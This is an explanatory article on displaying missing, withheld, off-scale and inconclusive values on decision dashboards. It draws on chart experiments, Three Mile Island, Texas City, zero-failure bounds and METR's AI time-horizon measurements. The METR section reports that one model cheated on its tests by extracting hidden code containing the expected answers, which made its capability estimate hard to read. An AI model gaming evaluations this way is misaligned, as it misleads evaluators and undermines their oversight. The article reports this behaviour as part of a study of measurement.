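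### When the vendor decides what to publish

A fact-checker usually leaves a headline unmarked for lack of time. But when a vendor withholds a test result, as Model D's vendor does in the invoice example, the decision to withhold it is evidence.

Economists have a standard argument that such silence should count heavily against a product. Suppose five vendors' models have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is the worst. If buyers assume a withheld score is average, which is 3, the vendors with a 4 or a 5 will publish. The withheld scores now average 2, so the vendor with a 3 publishes too. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so the vendor with a 2 also publishes. Only the vendor with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers should treat a withheld score as a 1.

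In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender held private information and could choose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld, so withholding bad news benefited senders. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average.

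Operators of decision-support displays seldom get feedback that tells them what was behind a blank cell. A company that rejects Model D will probably never learn its score. If it buys D and the model makes serious mistakes a year later, few people will connect them with the blank cell they saw when choosing it.

A display can also make it easier to hide a bad result. Suppose the five vendors above are joined by five who have not tested their models, and that the untested models would also average 3. If the dashboard shows the same dash for "not tested" and "withheld", buyers cannot tell the untested models from those with withheld scores of 1 and 2. The models shown with a dash then average (5 × 3 + 2 × 1.5) / 7, or about 2.6, so a vendor with a 2 gains by withholding it. Separate labels would remove this advantage, because buyers could assume a 3 for untested models and be much more suspicious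 of withheld results. This argument is weaker if vendors have other reasons for confidentiality, such as a contract that forbids them to publish any result.

A column on the economics website VoxEU about the disclosure experiments urges policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". A label such as "Tested, result withheld by vendor" would help customers do this.

### Gaps that nobody notices

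These explanations all assume that the reader notices the gap and draws a conclusion from it. Consumer psychologists have also studied omission neglect, the tendency to overlook missing information and judge from what is present. A buyer who sees a camera's price and resolution may form a firm opinion of it without noticing that the description omits battery life. People are more likely to notice such an omission if they know the subject well, or if another product's description includes the missing detail.

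Readers may give an untested model too much credit because they assume it was checked and passed (the implied truth effect), or because they never wondered whether a test existed. These errors need different remedies. A sentence such as "We checked 10% of these models" helps readers who overestimated how many were checked, but does little for those who never thought about testing. They would need to see an empty, labelled cell for the test. Missing points in a chart and automated aids that fail to report a fault raise the same problem, because people have to notice that something is absent.

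The browser padlock caused both kinds of mistake. For many years, browsers showed a small padlock next to a web address when the connection was encrypted, meaning that others on the network could not read what passed between the user and the site. A fraudulent shop could easily get a padlock, yet many people took it as a sign that they could trust the site. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon in 2023, after its research found that few people understood exactly what the padlock meant.

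Once most sites had a padlock, it revealed little about whether a site was honest. If 95% of honest sites and 90% of fraudulent ones have a padlock, and both types of site are equally common, then by Bayes' rule a padlock raises the probability that a site is honest only from 0.50 to 0.51. A missing padlock lowers it to 0.33, so the absence would have been the more useful signal, but many people did not notice when the small icon was missing. In 2018, Chrome began showing the words "Not secure" beside the address of every unencrypted page, so people no longer had to notice a missing icon.

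### When a missing label counts against an item

People sometimes react to missing information with suspicion. In the third group of Study 2, where true headlines could also carry a label, participants were less willing to share unlabelled headlines than the control group was, even though a missing label gave no information about whether a headline was true. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that factors other than accuracy also influence sharing. A person might see no reason to risk their reputation on an unchecked story when checked ones are available.

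People also become suspicious without any labels if they believe a collection contains bad items they cannot identify. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only when participants thought the set mixed human and AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon's bookshop as such a mixture. Readers there have no reliable way to verify who or what wrote a book, so they can suspect any book, including those by human authors.

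A general warning can have the same effect. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, some participants saw a message about misleading articles on social media, with advice on how to spot them. The message reduced belief in false headlines, but also in true ones. Tags on individual headlines did not have this side effect. A dashboard banner reading "Some of these results may be unreliable" could similarly make operators doubt sound results along with faulty ones.

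The labels on surrounding items therefore strongly influence how people read a missing label. When the only labels are warnings, an unlabeled item tends to gain a little trust, but when good items are labeled too, it stands out and loses some. A dash for Model A would probably look harmless in a column where the only other entries were red flags, but it would look worrying among five green "Passed" labels, even though nobody has tested the model in either case.

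Labelling good results has a drawback, since true headlines that nobody had checked also fared worse in Study 2. On a news site, accurate stories from small publishers could lose readers. A company choosing a model to pay its invoices risks less by being too suspicious of an untested one, because it can run the test.

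## Which ways of marking missing data have been tested?

Most tests of how to mark missing data have used charts, where a reader can compare a gap with the points around it. The experiments measure which display people prefer, how confident they feel, and whether they answer correctly. Results often differ across these measures, so a display that people like and trust may not help them answer correctly.

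### One series drawn six ways

Suppose a company counts the wrong payments that one of its invoice models makes each week. Over eight weeks, the log shows 4, 5, 7, blank, blank, 6, 5 and 4. The logging program crashed in weeks 4 and 5 because wrong payments arrived faster than it could record them. Bank statements later show 15 and 18 in those weeks, so the true average was 8 a week.

| How the chart treats weeks 4 and 5 | Average a reader would work out | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
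|---|---|---|
| Plots them as zero | 3.9 | The model had two perfect weeks. |
| Leaves them out and joins the line from week 3 to week 6 | 5.2 | Somebody counted every week, and nothing unusual happened. |
| Leaves a gap | 5.2 | The missing weeks were like the others, or the model was switched off. |
| Leaves a gap marked "logging program crashed" | 5.2 | The fault affected only the log and had nothing to do with the payments. |
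| Fills in 6.7 and 6.3, estimated from the weeks on either side | 5.5 | Somebody counted six or seven mistakes in each week. |
| Fills in the same estimates with error bars | 5.5 | The true counts lie inside the bars, between about 5 and 8. |

None of the six charts would lead an operator to estimate an average near 8. The error bars extend about 1.2 in each direction, the standard deviation of the six known counts. They show how much the count varies between ordinary weeks, but the log failed because these weeks were not ordinary. The gap labeled with a reason is probably the most useful, because an operator who reads "logging program crashed" may ask why it crashed.

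A single software setting may determine how a chart shows missing data. TIBCO's *Displaying Missing Data Values in a Graph*, a manual for reporting software, describes options to show zeros, a gap, a dotted line down to zero, or a dotted line across the gap. In a bar chart, a zero and a gap look the same because a bar of height zero is invisible.

### Which displays people prefer

Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd published one of the first experiments on this question in 2005. They asked 30 people to interpret graphs in one of three designs, which plotted missing values as zero, left a gap in the line, or left a gap and added an icon giving the reason. *Visualization of missing data*, a survey by Alsufyani, Forshaw and Johansson Fernstad (2024), reports that people did not always notice that data were missing when a default value had replaced them. Even those who noticed sometimes drew general conclusions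 from the partial data. Participants liked the icon best.

The experiment found no significant differences between the designs, and people interpreted the graphs confidently even when critical data were missing. With about ten people per design, it could have detected only a very large difference, so it is weak evidence that the design doesn't matter.

Andreasson and Riveiro (2014), in *Effects of Visualizing Missing Data*, had people make decisions using displays that showed missing data as an empty space, a fuzzy image, or an empty space with an explanation. Participants strongly preferred the explained empty space and disliked the fuzzy image. They were also significantly more confident in their decisions with the explained empty space than with the fuzzy image, and they made the most risky choices with the explained empty space.

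Someone who knows why a value is missing may have good reason to make a risky choice, but an explanation can also reassure people more than it should. In the invoice example, "logging program crashed" could persuade an operator that the payments were fine. A designer who asked users only which display they liked would choose the one that explains the gap, without learning how it affected their decisions.

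### Line and bar charts with values missing at random

*Where's My Data?* (Song and Szafir, 2018), a much larger study, varied how missing values were estimated separately from how the estimates were drawn. The researchers recruited 303 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk for four experiments, two with line charts and two with bar charts. Each chart showed the number of tweets per minute over an hour. The researchers removed 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the 60 values at random and replaced them with zeros, with the average of the remaining values, or with points on a straight line between the neighbouring values. Each chart used one of seven styles for the replacements, including one that left them out.

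In one task, participants judged whether the first or second half-hour had more tweets on average, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. They also rated their confidence and the data's credibility, completeness and reliability from 1 to 7. Song and Szafir combined the completeness and reliability ratings into a score for perceived quality. The table shows some results for this task, averaged over the three kinds of fill.

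| Treatment of the missing minutes | Perceived quality, line charts | Correct, line charts | Perceived quality, bar charts | Correct, bar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.60 | 74.0% | 3.60 | 76.4% |
| Fill in a bright colour | 4.3 | 77.0% | 4.71 | 83.2% |
| Fill with an error bar, as part of the line or on a full bar | 4.53 | 76.5% | 4.82 | 81.5% |
| Fill with an error bar, as a separate point | 3.85 | 76.0% | 4.26 | 75.7% |

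In the line charts, the style changed perceived quality by almost a point but had no significant effect on accuracy. In the bar charts, it affected both, and participants did best with coloured bars and with bars that had error bars. In a second task, participants judged which half-hour had the larger overall rate of change, and the style had no significant effect on accuracy in either type of chart.

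In the line charts, the values used to fill the gaps mattered more than the style in which they were drawn. Participants identified the higher average correctly in 81.2% of trials when gaps were filled with a straight line, 76.5% when they were filled with averages and 70.6% when they were filled with zeros. Participants also gave the zeros the lowest quality rating, so they seem to have been partly suspicious of them, but they still made the most errors with them. In the bar charts, zeros also reduced accuracy in comparing averages, from 80.5% with straight-line fills to 75.1%.

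These percentages include the fills in the correct answer, so a participant could agree with the chart and still be wrong about the original data. This probably explains an odd result in the bar charts, where zeros appeared to improve judgements of the rate of change. The improvement disappeared when Song and Szafir scored the answers without the fills. For averages, zeros did worst under both scoring methods.

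Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy across the two tasks. With line charts, participants correctly identified the higher average in about 79% of trials, but the larger rate of change in only about 63%. Yet participants were more confident when judging the rate of change. Their average confidence in each style was between about 5.1 and 5.5, compared with about 4.3 to 4.7 when identifying the higher average. Different people did the two tasks, which may partly explain the difference in confidence.

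### Scatterplots where one group loses more points

Removing values at random is a mild test because the remaining values are still a fair sample, so leaving a gap makes the average less precise without biasing it. Real data often go missing in a pattern. If the invoice program loses more records of French payments than of English ones, and the model makes more mistakes in French, the error rate calculated from the surviving records will be too low.

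Sarma, Guo and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*, tested this situation with scatterplots of 50 points in two colours. They removed a value from 30% or 50% of the points, more often from one colour than the other, and estimated the missing values from the rest of the data. Their analysis covered 202 people, each of whom saw one of six displays:

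- no missing points at all;
- estimates as hollow circles;
- hollow circles with bars showing a 95% confidence interval;
- curves showing how likely each possible value was;
- shading that faded as values became less likely;
- an animation of 50 possible versions of the data.

Each participant estimated the average of one variable and adjusted a line to fit the trend in the points. The researchers measured bias, the average error across all answers, and precision, the consistency of the answers. If the true average is 50, answers of 40, 50 and 60 have no bias but are imprecise, while answers of 44, 45 and 46 are precise but biased.

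When estimating the average, people whose charts omitted the missing points had the largest bias. They were also the most confident. The estimated chance that a typical participant would rate their confidence at 3 or more out of 5 was 64% when the points were omitted, 52% with hollow circles and 31% with confidence intervals, which produced the least bias. The researchers had expected omitting the points to reduce confidence, because they had told every participant what share of the data was missing. Stating that share beside a chart may therefore do little to correct the impression the chart gives.

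Compared with plain hollow circles, the confidence intervals had a 98% probability of reducing bias, but also an 87% probability of reducing precision, meaning that people's answers were less consistent. An organisation that averages many people's estimates would probably prefer the intervals. The choice is less clear for a single operator making one decision, because one person's estimate can be far from the truth even when the group's average is unbiased.

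No display consistently helped participants fit trends. Hollow circles probably reduced bias when 30% of the points had a missing value but not when 50% did, while the animation probably reduced it at 50% but not at 30%. The confidence intervals probably increased bias at both levels. Participants had to consider uncertainty along both axes to fit a trend, so the extra marks may have overloaded them. Their confidence again had little relation to their accuracy. Its correlation with the size of their error was −0.16 for averages and −0.01 for trends, where −1 would be a perfect match between confidence and accuracy.

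The eight-week payment series is harder to handle than the cases tested in either experiment. Its missing values are missing because they were high, and nothing else in the log shows that they were high. An estimate based on the recorded weeks would be too low, however the chart displays it. Sarma and colleagues left this type of missing data out of their study because it needs more complex estimation methods. This type matters a great deal for safety because an extreme event can destroy the measurement of it.

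### Choosing stocks with missing figures

People using a decision-support interface can often avoid options they know too little about. Song, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, gave 18 people a hypothetical sum to invest in 81 anonymised stocks, some with missing figures. Nine used a scatterplot that hid any stock missing a value on either axis and stated how many were hidden. The other nine saw those stocks plotted at estimated positions with error bars.

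Six of the nine people in the first group had trouble telling which stocks or figures were missing. They often changed their strategy partway through because a stock they wanted to compare had disappeared from the chart. People with error bars usually kept to their original plan. One said that including a stock with a missing figure was now a deliberate choice, which made them more confident in their selections.

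Participants expressed this confidence in interviews rather than rating it on a scale. They did rate mental demand, which averaged 8.2 out of 10 with hidden stocks and 7.3 with error bars, but the difference was not significant in such a small sample. The results include no measure of portfolio quality, so they cannot show whether the more confident group chose better stocks.

Participants also wanted to know what the error bars meant. The researchers had estimated each missing value from the three most similar stocks and used the standard deviation for the bar. The interface didn't show this, and four people suggested labeling the range as a 95% confidence interval. One said that such a label might make them more willing to pick a stock within that range. The label would have been wrong, since the standard deviation of three similar stocks is not a 95% confidence interval for a fourth.

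### Plausible fills and visible gaps

In the line charts that Song and Szafir tested, participants trusted an error bar on an unbroken line much more than one on a detached point, although both kinds of chart contained the same information. They also rated the data's quality higher when an unbroken line passed through false zeros with error bars than in the other charts with zeros. The rating was 4.09 for zeros on the unbroken line and 3.50 for zeros on detached points. Participants correctly identified the higher average in only about 69% of trials with the unbroken line, and their accuracy with detached points was almost the same.

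Song and Szafir warn that such a display may keep perceived quality high while actual quality falls, which could distort decisions. They call for further testing of this possibility because it rests on a drop in ratings that they did not observe. The risk is still easy to understand, since a smooth line looks like a continuous measurement and most people associate error bars with careful science.

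A visible gap instead lowered ratings of the data, but did not significantly change accuracy in the line charts. The lower ratings are a weak reason to avoid gaps, because half of the quality score came from asking how complete the data were. People who rate a chart as incomplete when 30% of its values are missing have read it correctly.

Whether lower confidence is useful depends on what people can do about it. Participants in this study had to choose one of the two half-hours, and those in the scatterplot study had to give a number. Neither group could answer "I can't tell" or ask for the missing data. An operator who doubts a risk figure can repeat the test or hold back a payment. Prompting such actions might be the main benefit of showing that data are missing, but an experiment that forces an answer cannot measure it.

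A good estimate corrected much of the bias in the scatterplots, and straight-line fills produced better answers than zeros. If a sensor misses one reading in an otherwise steady series, filling in the value is unlikely to mislead anyone. Fills are most justified when the missing value closely resembles its neighbours and the chart marks it as an estimate. In the tests with bars, marking estimates in a bright colour lowered neither accuracy nor perceived quality.

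The best display also depends on the question people need to answer. Alsufyani and colleagues describe a 732-person experiment by Bäuerle and colleagues on parallel coordinates, a type of chart that draws each item as a line across several vertical axes. A separate axis for missing values worked best for estimating how much was missing. Leaving the lines out worked best for spotting unusual items, and both that and filling in estimates worked well for trends.

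### How far the findings apply to safety displays

The survey by Alsufyani and colleagues found only six papers that evaluate displays of missing data. All six concern charts or similar plots, and none compares a dash, "N/A", a grey cell and the words "no data" on a dashboard. Such comparisons may exist outside the visualisation literature, in medicine or industrial control.

*Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) uses the confidence ratings from the scatterplot study to check whether AI agents rate charts as people do, so it does not necessarily add new evidence about people. Agreement between agents and people would not show that either group's confidence was justified, because confidence was only weakly related to accuracy in the original experiment.

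The findings also come from people who had little at stake. In the two largest studies described in detail above, participants were online workers who earned $1 or $3 and began with a tutorial on the missing data and how the charts displayed them. An operator may never have had such a tutorial, or may have had it months ago. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people interpret a mark they understand than of whether they notice it while an alarm is sounding. The experiments also didn't include a line chart that joined the points on either side of a gap without marking it, which is probably the hardest case to notice.

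In a chart of 60 values that mostly lie well above zero, a sudden drop to zero looks odd, and participants gave such charts lower ratings. A single risk figure shown as "0.00" in a dashboard cell has no surrounding values to compare it with, so false zeros could easily do more harm there than in the charts. A blank cell may be easier to notice than a missing minute in an hour of data, but the reader has nothing from which to estimate the missing value.

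## How should a value off the scale or without a finite limit be shown?

The company knows only that Model E's loss is above $10,000, so statisticians would call the loss a censored value. A thermometer that stops at 700°F also produces a censored value when the true temperature is 1,100°F, because its reading shows only that the temperature is above 700°F. If the display replaces that reading with a dash, or with a symbol that also stands for a broken thermometer, the operator can't tell that the temperature is above 700°F.

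### The question marks at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water for more than two hours through a relief valve that had stuck open. The water level fell below the top of the fuel, and the fuel overheated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later investigated what people at the station had known that day and whom they had told.

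According to the NRC's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island*, when staff checked the temperatures at the top of the core on the station's computer, it printed question marks for many of the sensors. The computer printed a question mark if a sensor had failed or if the temperature was above 700°F. Technicians then connected test equipment directly to the sensor wiring. Ivan Porter, who was working with them, took five readings to the station manager, Gary Miller. They ran from under 100°F to over 2,000°F, and the staff judged them unreliable. Porter warned that the sensors could have melted and formed new junctions, in which case they might show almost anything.

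Some of the technicians had concluded from the readings that the core could be uncovered, but Porter didn't pass this on. A complete set of readings, taken after he left, never reached Miller or the other key staff that day. At 4:10 p.m., a supervisor told the NRC that the computers were printing question marks, which he said meant a fault in the sensor or its computer connection. He did not mention that the computers also printed question marks when a temperature was above their range. This was the first the NRC had heard about these sensors, almost four hours after it first asked. The investigators concluded that nobody had withheld information on purpose.

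James Seelinger, who knew about the question marks, did conclude that the temperatures were probably out of range. Miller already believed that the core was hot and took the high readings as a rough sign of why the computer had gone off the scale, so a display reading "more than 700°F" would have given him little new information. Despite believing the core was hot, he did not conclude that it had been uncovered. Such a display would probably have helped the NRC more, because its officials were on the telephone and had no other instruments to look at.

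Another off-scale reading was enough to show that something was badly wrong. The gauge for the pipes carrying hot water out of the reactor stopped at 620°F. When one pipe passed that point, the pressure was about 700 pounds per square inch, at which water boils at about 505°F. "More than 620°F" therefore proved that the pipe held superheated steam, whatever the exact temperature. The staff instead questioned whether the sensors worked properly in steam. Technicians measured 729°F at 8:22 a.m., but people at first disbelieved such readings because they were so high and outside the calibrated range. A display could have shown both facts together: "more than 620°F; water boils at about 505°F at this pressure".

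Knowing which end of the scale a value has passed can also mislead operators. Within six minutes of the start of the accident, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, rose above the top of its 400-inch scale. The operators thought the system was becoming too full and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, although the reactor was losing water through the valve. The panel had no better indicator of how much water covered the core than the tank's level, which was a poor guide.

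The doubts about the sensors were reasonable, and settling them took years. *TMI-2* (Rempe and Knudson, 2013) reviewed over 100 references on how the instruments had performed. Investigators had compared sensors with one another, run calculations and tested similar sensors in laboratories. In an emergency, operators have time to do little more than compare sensors. When software can't distinguish a very hot sensor from a failed one, showing "above 700°F or sensor fault" beside the neighbouring readings would be more accurate than showing either message alone.

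### The valve light and the level gauge at Texas City

The relief valve at Three Mile Island should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident. Its light on the control panel showed whether the solenoid, the electromagnet that operates the valve, was on. The solenoid switched off, so the panel showed the valve as closed. But the valve had stayed open, and an operator didn't shut a second valve in the same line until 2 hours and 19 minutes after the accident began. The operators had noticed that the relief valve's outlet pipe was 35°F hotter than the others, but they thought the valve was only leaking.

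"Close signal sent" would have been an accurate label for the light. It would also have shown the operators that the panel had no measurement of the valve's position. They couldn't see that this measurement was missing because the panel showed a related value in its place.

At BP's Texas City refinery, a level gauge gave an ordinary reading after the liquid had risen far above its range. On 23 March 2005, workers overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up, and flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people. The tower was 170 feet tall, but the gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report, the gauge read about 7.9 feet shortly before the explosion, when the true level was about 158 feet by the board's calculation.

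The gauge measured the level by how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged weight. Once the liquid covers the weight completely, the buoyancy no longer depends on the liquid's depth, only on its density. The gauge was calibrated for a denser liquid than the one in the tower, so it read below 100% even with the weight fully covered. As the liquid warmed and became less dense, the reading drifted down while the level rose.

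An off-scale symbol would not have appeared, because the control system received a plausible number. But liquid had been flowing into the tower for hours while almost none flowed out, and the board criticised the control system for not showing the two flows on the same screen. A running total of inflow minus outflow would have contradicted the gauge long before the tower was full.

### What clipping and blanking lose

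Software often clips a value above the top of the scale, replacing it with the highest value the scale allows. Suppose five sensors have a limit of 700°F and the true temperatures are 650, 680, 690, 1,100 and 2,000°F. The temperature at the third sensor then rises from 690 to 720°F.

| Treatment of temperatures above 700°F | Average before the rise | Average after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 673°F | 665°F |
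| Clip them to 700°F | 684°F | 686°F |
| Clip them and add "at least" | at least 684°F | at least 686°F |
| True average, which the operator cannot see | 1,024°F | 1,030°F |

Leaving out the off-scale readings makes the core appear to cool as it heats up, because each sensor that gets too hot drops out of the average. Clipping those readings to the top of the scale gives an average that is far too low, but adding "at least" makes it a correct lower bound. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, does better than either. Before the rise, it is 690°F no matter how hot the two off-scale sensors are. After the rise, it is "more than 700°F".

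Clipping also flattens a trend. Both hot pipes at Three Mile Island stayed above 700°F for about seven hours, and a line at the top of a chart for that long could look like a stable temperature. With a label such as ">700°F, top of scale, since 06:10", the operator can see that the line is flat because the temperature is above the instrument's range. On a small screen, one word can show whether a value is too high or too low to measure. Many home blood-glucose meters show "HI" or "LO" for results outside their range, a distinction that matters because high and low glucose call for opposite treatment.

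To show such a label, the software has to distinguish an off-scale reading from a fault. Many industrial sensors report measurements as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Under NE 43, a recommendation from NAMUR, an association of companies that use process automation, a measurement may go slightly past the end of the scale, to 20.5 milliamps, while a current of 21 or more signals a fault. If a program clips everything above 20, off-scale readings and these faults look the same. The convention helps only with faults that the sensor can detect, so it would not have caught the bad calibration at Texas City.

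### Zero failures in 100 trials, in 10 and in none

A count of zero can hide an open end in the same way as a clipped temperature. The reasoning that gave an upper bound of 0.3% for 1,000 payments without a mistake works for any number of independent trials. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A higher failure rate is possible, but it would produce a clean test less than one time in 20.

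| Trials | What a simple display shows | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 failures | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0 failures | 25.9% |
| 0 | 0 failures | 100% |

The formula divides by zero when *n* is 0, but the reasoning behind it still works. A test with no trials has no failures whatever the failure rate, so it can't rule out any rate. The upper bound is then 100%, which is true but uninformative. A checker that stops without a verdict also leaves every possibility open.

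Sorting models by their number of failures can put them in the wrong order. A model with one failure in 100 trials has an upper bound of about 4.7%, lower than the 25.9% for a model with none in 10. A company that wants to show a failure rate of at most 1% needs 299 trials without a failure, or almost 3,000 for a rate of at most 0.1%.

These bounds also assume that each trial provides new information. Suppose the 100 trial payments are ten invoices repeated ten times each, and the model always treats the same invoice the same way. The test then contains only ten useful trials, and its upper bound is 25.9%, not 3.0%. If the company's real invoices differ from the test invoices, neither figure applies to them.

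An upper bound may seem too pessimistic, since a model with no failures in ten trials probably fails less than a quarter of the time. It is reasonable to show an estimate as well. Treating all failure rates as equally likely before testing gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without a failure, which is 1.0% after 100 trials, 8.3% after 10 and 50% after none. The 50% comes entirely from the starting assumption, so an estimate shown without the number of trials can look like a test result when nobody has tested anything.

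"0 failures in 10 trials; true rate could be as high as 26%" fits in most table cells. For the untested model, "not tested" is better than "at most 100%", which a hurried reader could take as a prediction that the model always fails.

### METR's time horizons above 16 hours

Some AI evaluations have begun to run off the scale because models now complete most of their tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. Most models finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

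METR's researchers run a model six times on each task and fit a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

*P*(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the probability is one half.

The estimate becomes unstable when a model completes most of the longest tasks. Suppose *k* is 1 and the test includes ten 16-hour tasks. If the model completes eight of them, the formula gives a horizon of 64 hours. If it completes nine, the horizon is 144 hours, and if it completes all ten, these tasks alone give no finite horizon. Fitting the curve to shorter tasks as well reduces the jumps, but those tasks provide little evidence of where a strong model begins to fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded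 its test to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or longer.

The effect was already visible in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because the best models can complete nearly all the tasks in the test. METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's next measured model, Claude Mythos Preview, and in May it added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

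"At least 16 hours" is a weaker claim than "more than 700°F", because the thermometer's limit is a fixed point on an instrument, whereas METR's limit is a judgement about where its estimates stop being trustworthy. Errors in the task lengths can also make an estimate near that limit too high. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting these errors might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

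The human times also include censored values. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours, the mean is 6 hours. If a third person gave up after 16 hours, their time is "more than 16", and including it raises the mean to at least 8.3 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

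OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) reported how much the model's time horizon depended on how those attempts were treated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
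| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. It is finite but almost useless for most decisions, and it is not evidence that the model can do five-year projects.

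METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not fully automate AI research. A table with room for only one number would probably have shown 11.3 hours, slightly below the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and readers would have missed both the cheating and METR's judgement.

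METR warns against reading its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes a horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable, and it skips some models because its capacity is limited. A model's absence from the chart could mean that METR didn't measure it, or that the model was too capable or too prone to cheating for a reliable result. In early September 2026, the tracker's list of updates had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol.

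One remedy is to lengthen the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on 20 November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should raise the upper limit, but METR has had to estimate more of the human times for long tasks rather than measure them. The readings for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the older test, Time Horizon 1.1, and a display that keeps them should name that test.

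Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming METR's simple relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps are tenfold. A curve that bends within the tested range may be unreliable when extended beyond it.

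Sometimes a decision doesn't need the exact horizon. In September 2026, METR tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks chosen to help answer that question (METR, 2026). Similarly, a company that restricts every model with a horizon above eight hours can act on "at least 16 hours" without waiting for a longer test, provided it accepts METR's judgement that the lower limit is sound.

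### Drawing an interval with no reliable upper end

The missing-data experiments described earlier did not test open-ended intervals, so the comparison below is based on reasoning about how people might read them.

| Way of drawing the interval | Advantage | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Full bar on an ordinary axis | Distances are in proportion. | On a 20 cm axis reaching 11,400 hours, 16 hours is 0.3 mm from the start, so other models seem identical. |
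| Full bar on an axis where each step multiplies by ten | Short and long horizons both fit. | The far end looks like a measurement, and the bar looks shorter than it is. |
| Bar cut off at the edge of the chart | The chart stays compact. | The interval seems to end there. |
| Bar ending in an arrow | The reader sees which side is open. | The arrow could suggest that the value is rising. |
| Bar that fades out | The chart shows no false end. | Higher values seem less likely, which nobody has established. |
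| The words "at least 16 hours; no reliable upper limit" | The meaning is explicit. | Readers may miss the words when they compare many models quickly. |

An arrow with a short label is probably the best choice for Claude Mythos Preview. Each step on the axis can be ten times the last, and grey shading above 16 hours can mark where the test stops being reliable. The arrow should start at the limit of the test, without a dot in the middle of the bar, which would look like a best estimate. Astronomers mark objects too faint to measure with a similar arrow that points down from the brightest value the observation allows.

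GPT-5.6 Sol needs three bars, one for each way of treating cheating. Part of the range from 5 to 11,400 hours depends on whether a stolen answer counts as a success, which more trials would not settle. A single bar would suggest that the whole range is random variation that more trials would narrow. With separate bars, readers can see how much the result depends on the treatment of cheating and use the one they agree with.

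The model with no trials is hard to draw because its interval runs from 0% to 100%. Operators could easily mistake a solid bar across the whole cell for a failure rate of 100%, or for a completed test if the dashboard also has progress bars. An empty outline containing the words "not tested" avoids both mistakes. An unlimited budget should not use that outline or the arrow, because someone chose not to set a limit and no evidence is missing.

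## What should a display say when a checker cannot decide?

When a check is inconclusive, as it was for Model F, a display that can show only "passed" or "failed" has to show something false. It needs a third verdict, such as "undecided", and a short reason for it.

### Why a sound verifier needs a third answer

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. A program that never proves anything is sound, so the difficulty is answering every question while staying sound. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is either on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Verifiers can rule out most patterns in large groups, but no known method is fast in every case. A program that must answer "yes" or "no" when its time runs out has to guess, which makes it unsound.

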